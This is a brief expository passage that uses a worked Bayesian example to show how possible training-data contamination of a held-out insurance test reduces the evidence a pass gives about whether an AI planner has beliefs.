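Records also determine how much evidence a held-out test provides. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the planner's training secretly included the insurance test. A planner with beliefs would then pass with a probability of 0.79, the average of 0.6 if the test was new and 0.98 if it was included. A planner without beliefs would pass with a probability of 0.55, the average of 0.15 and 0.95. A pass would raise the probability of belief from 0.51 to about 0.60. If the firm could show that the test was new, a pass would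 raise it to 0.80.
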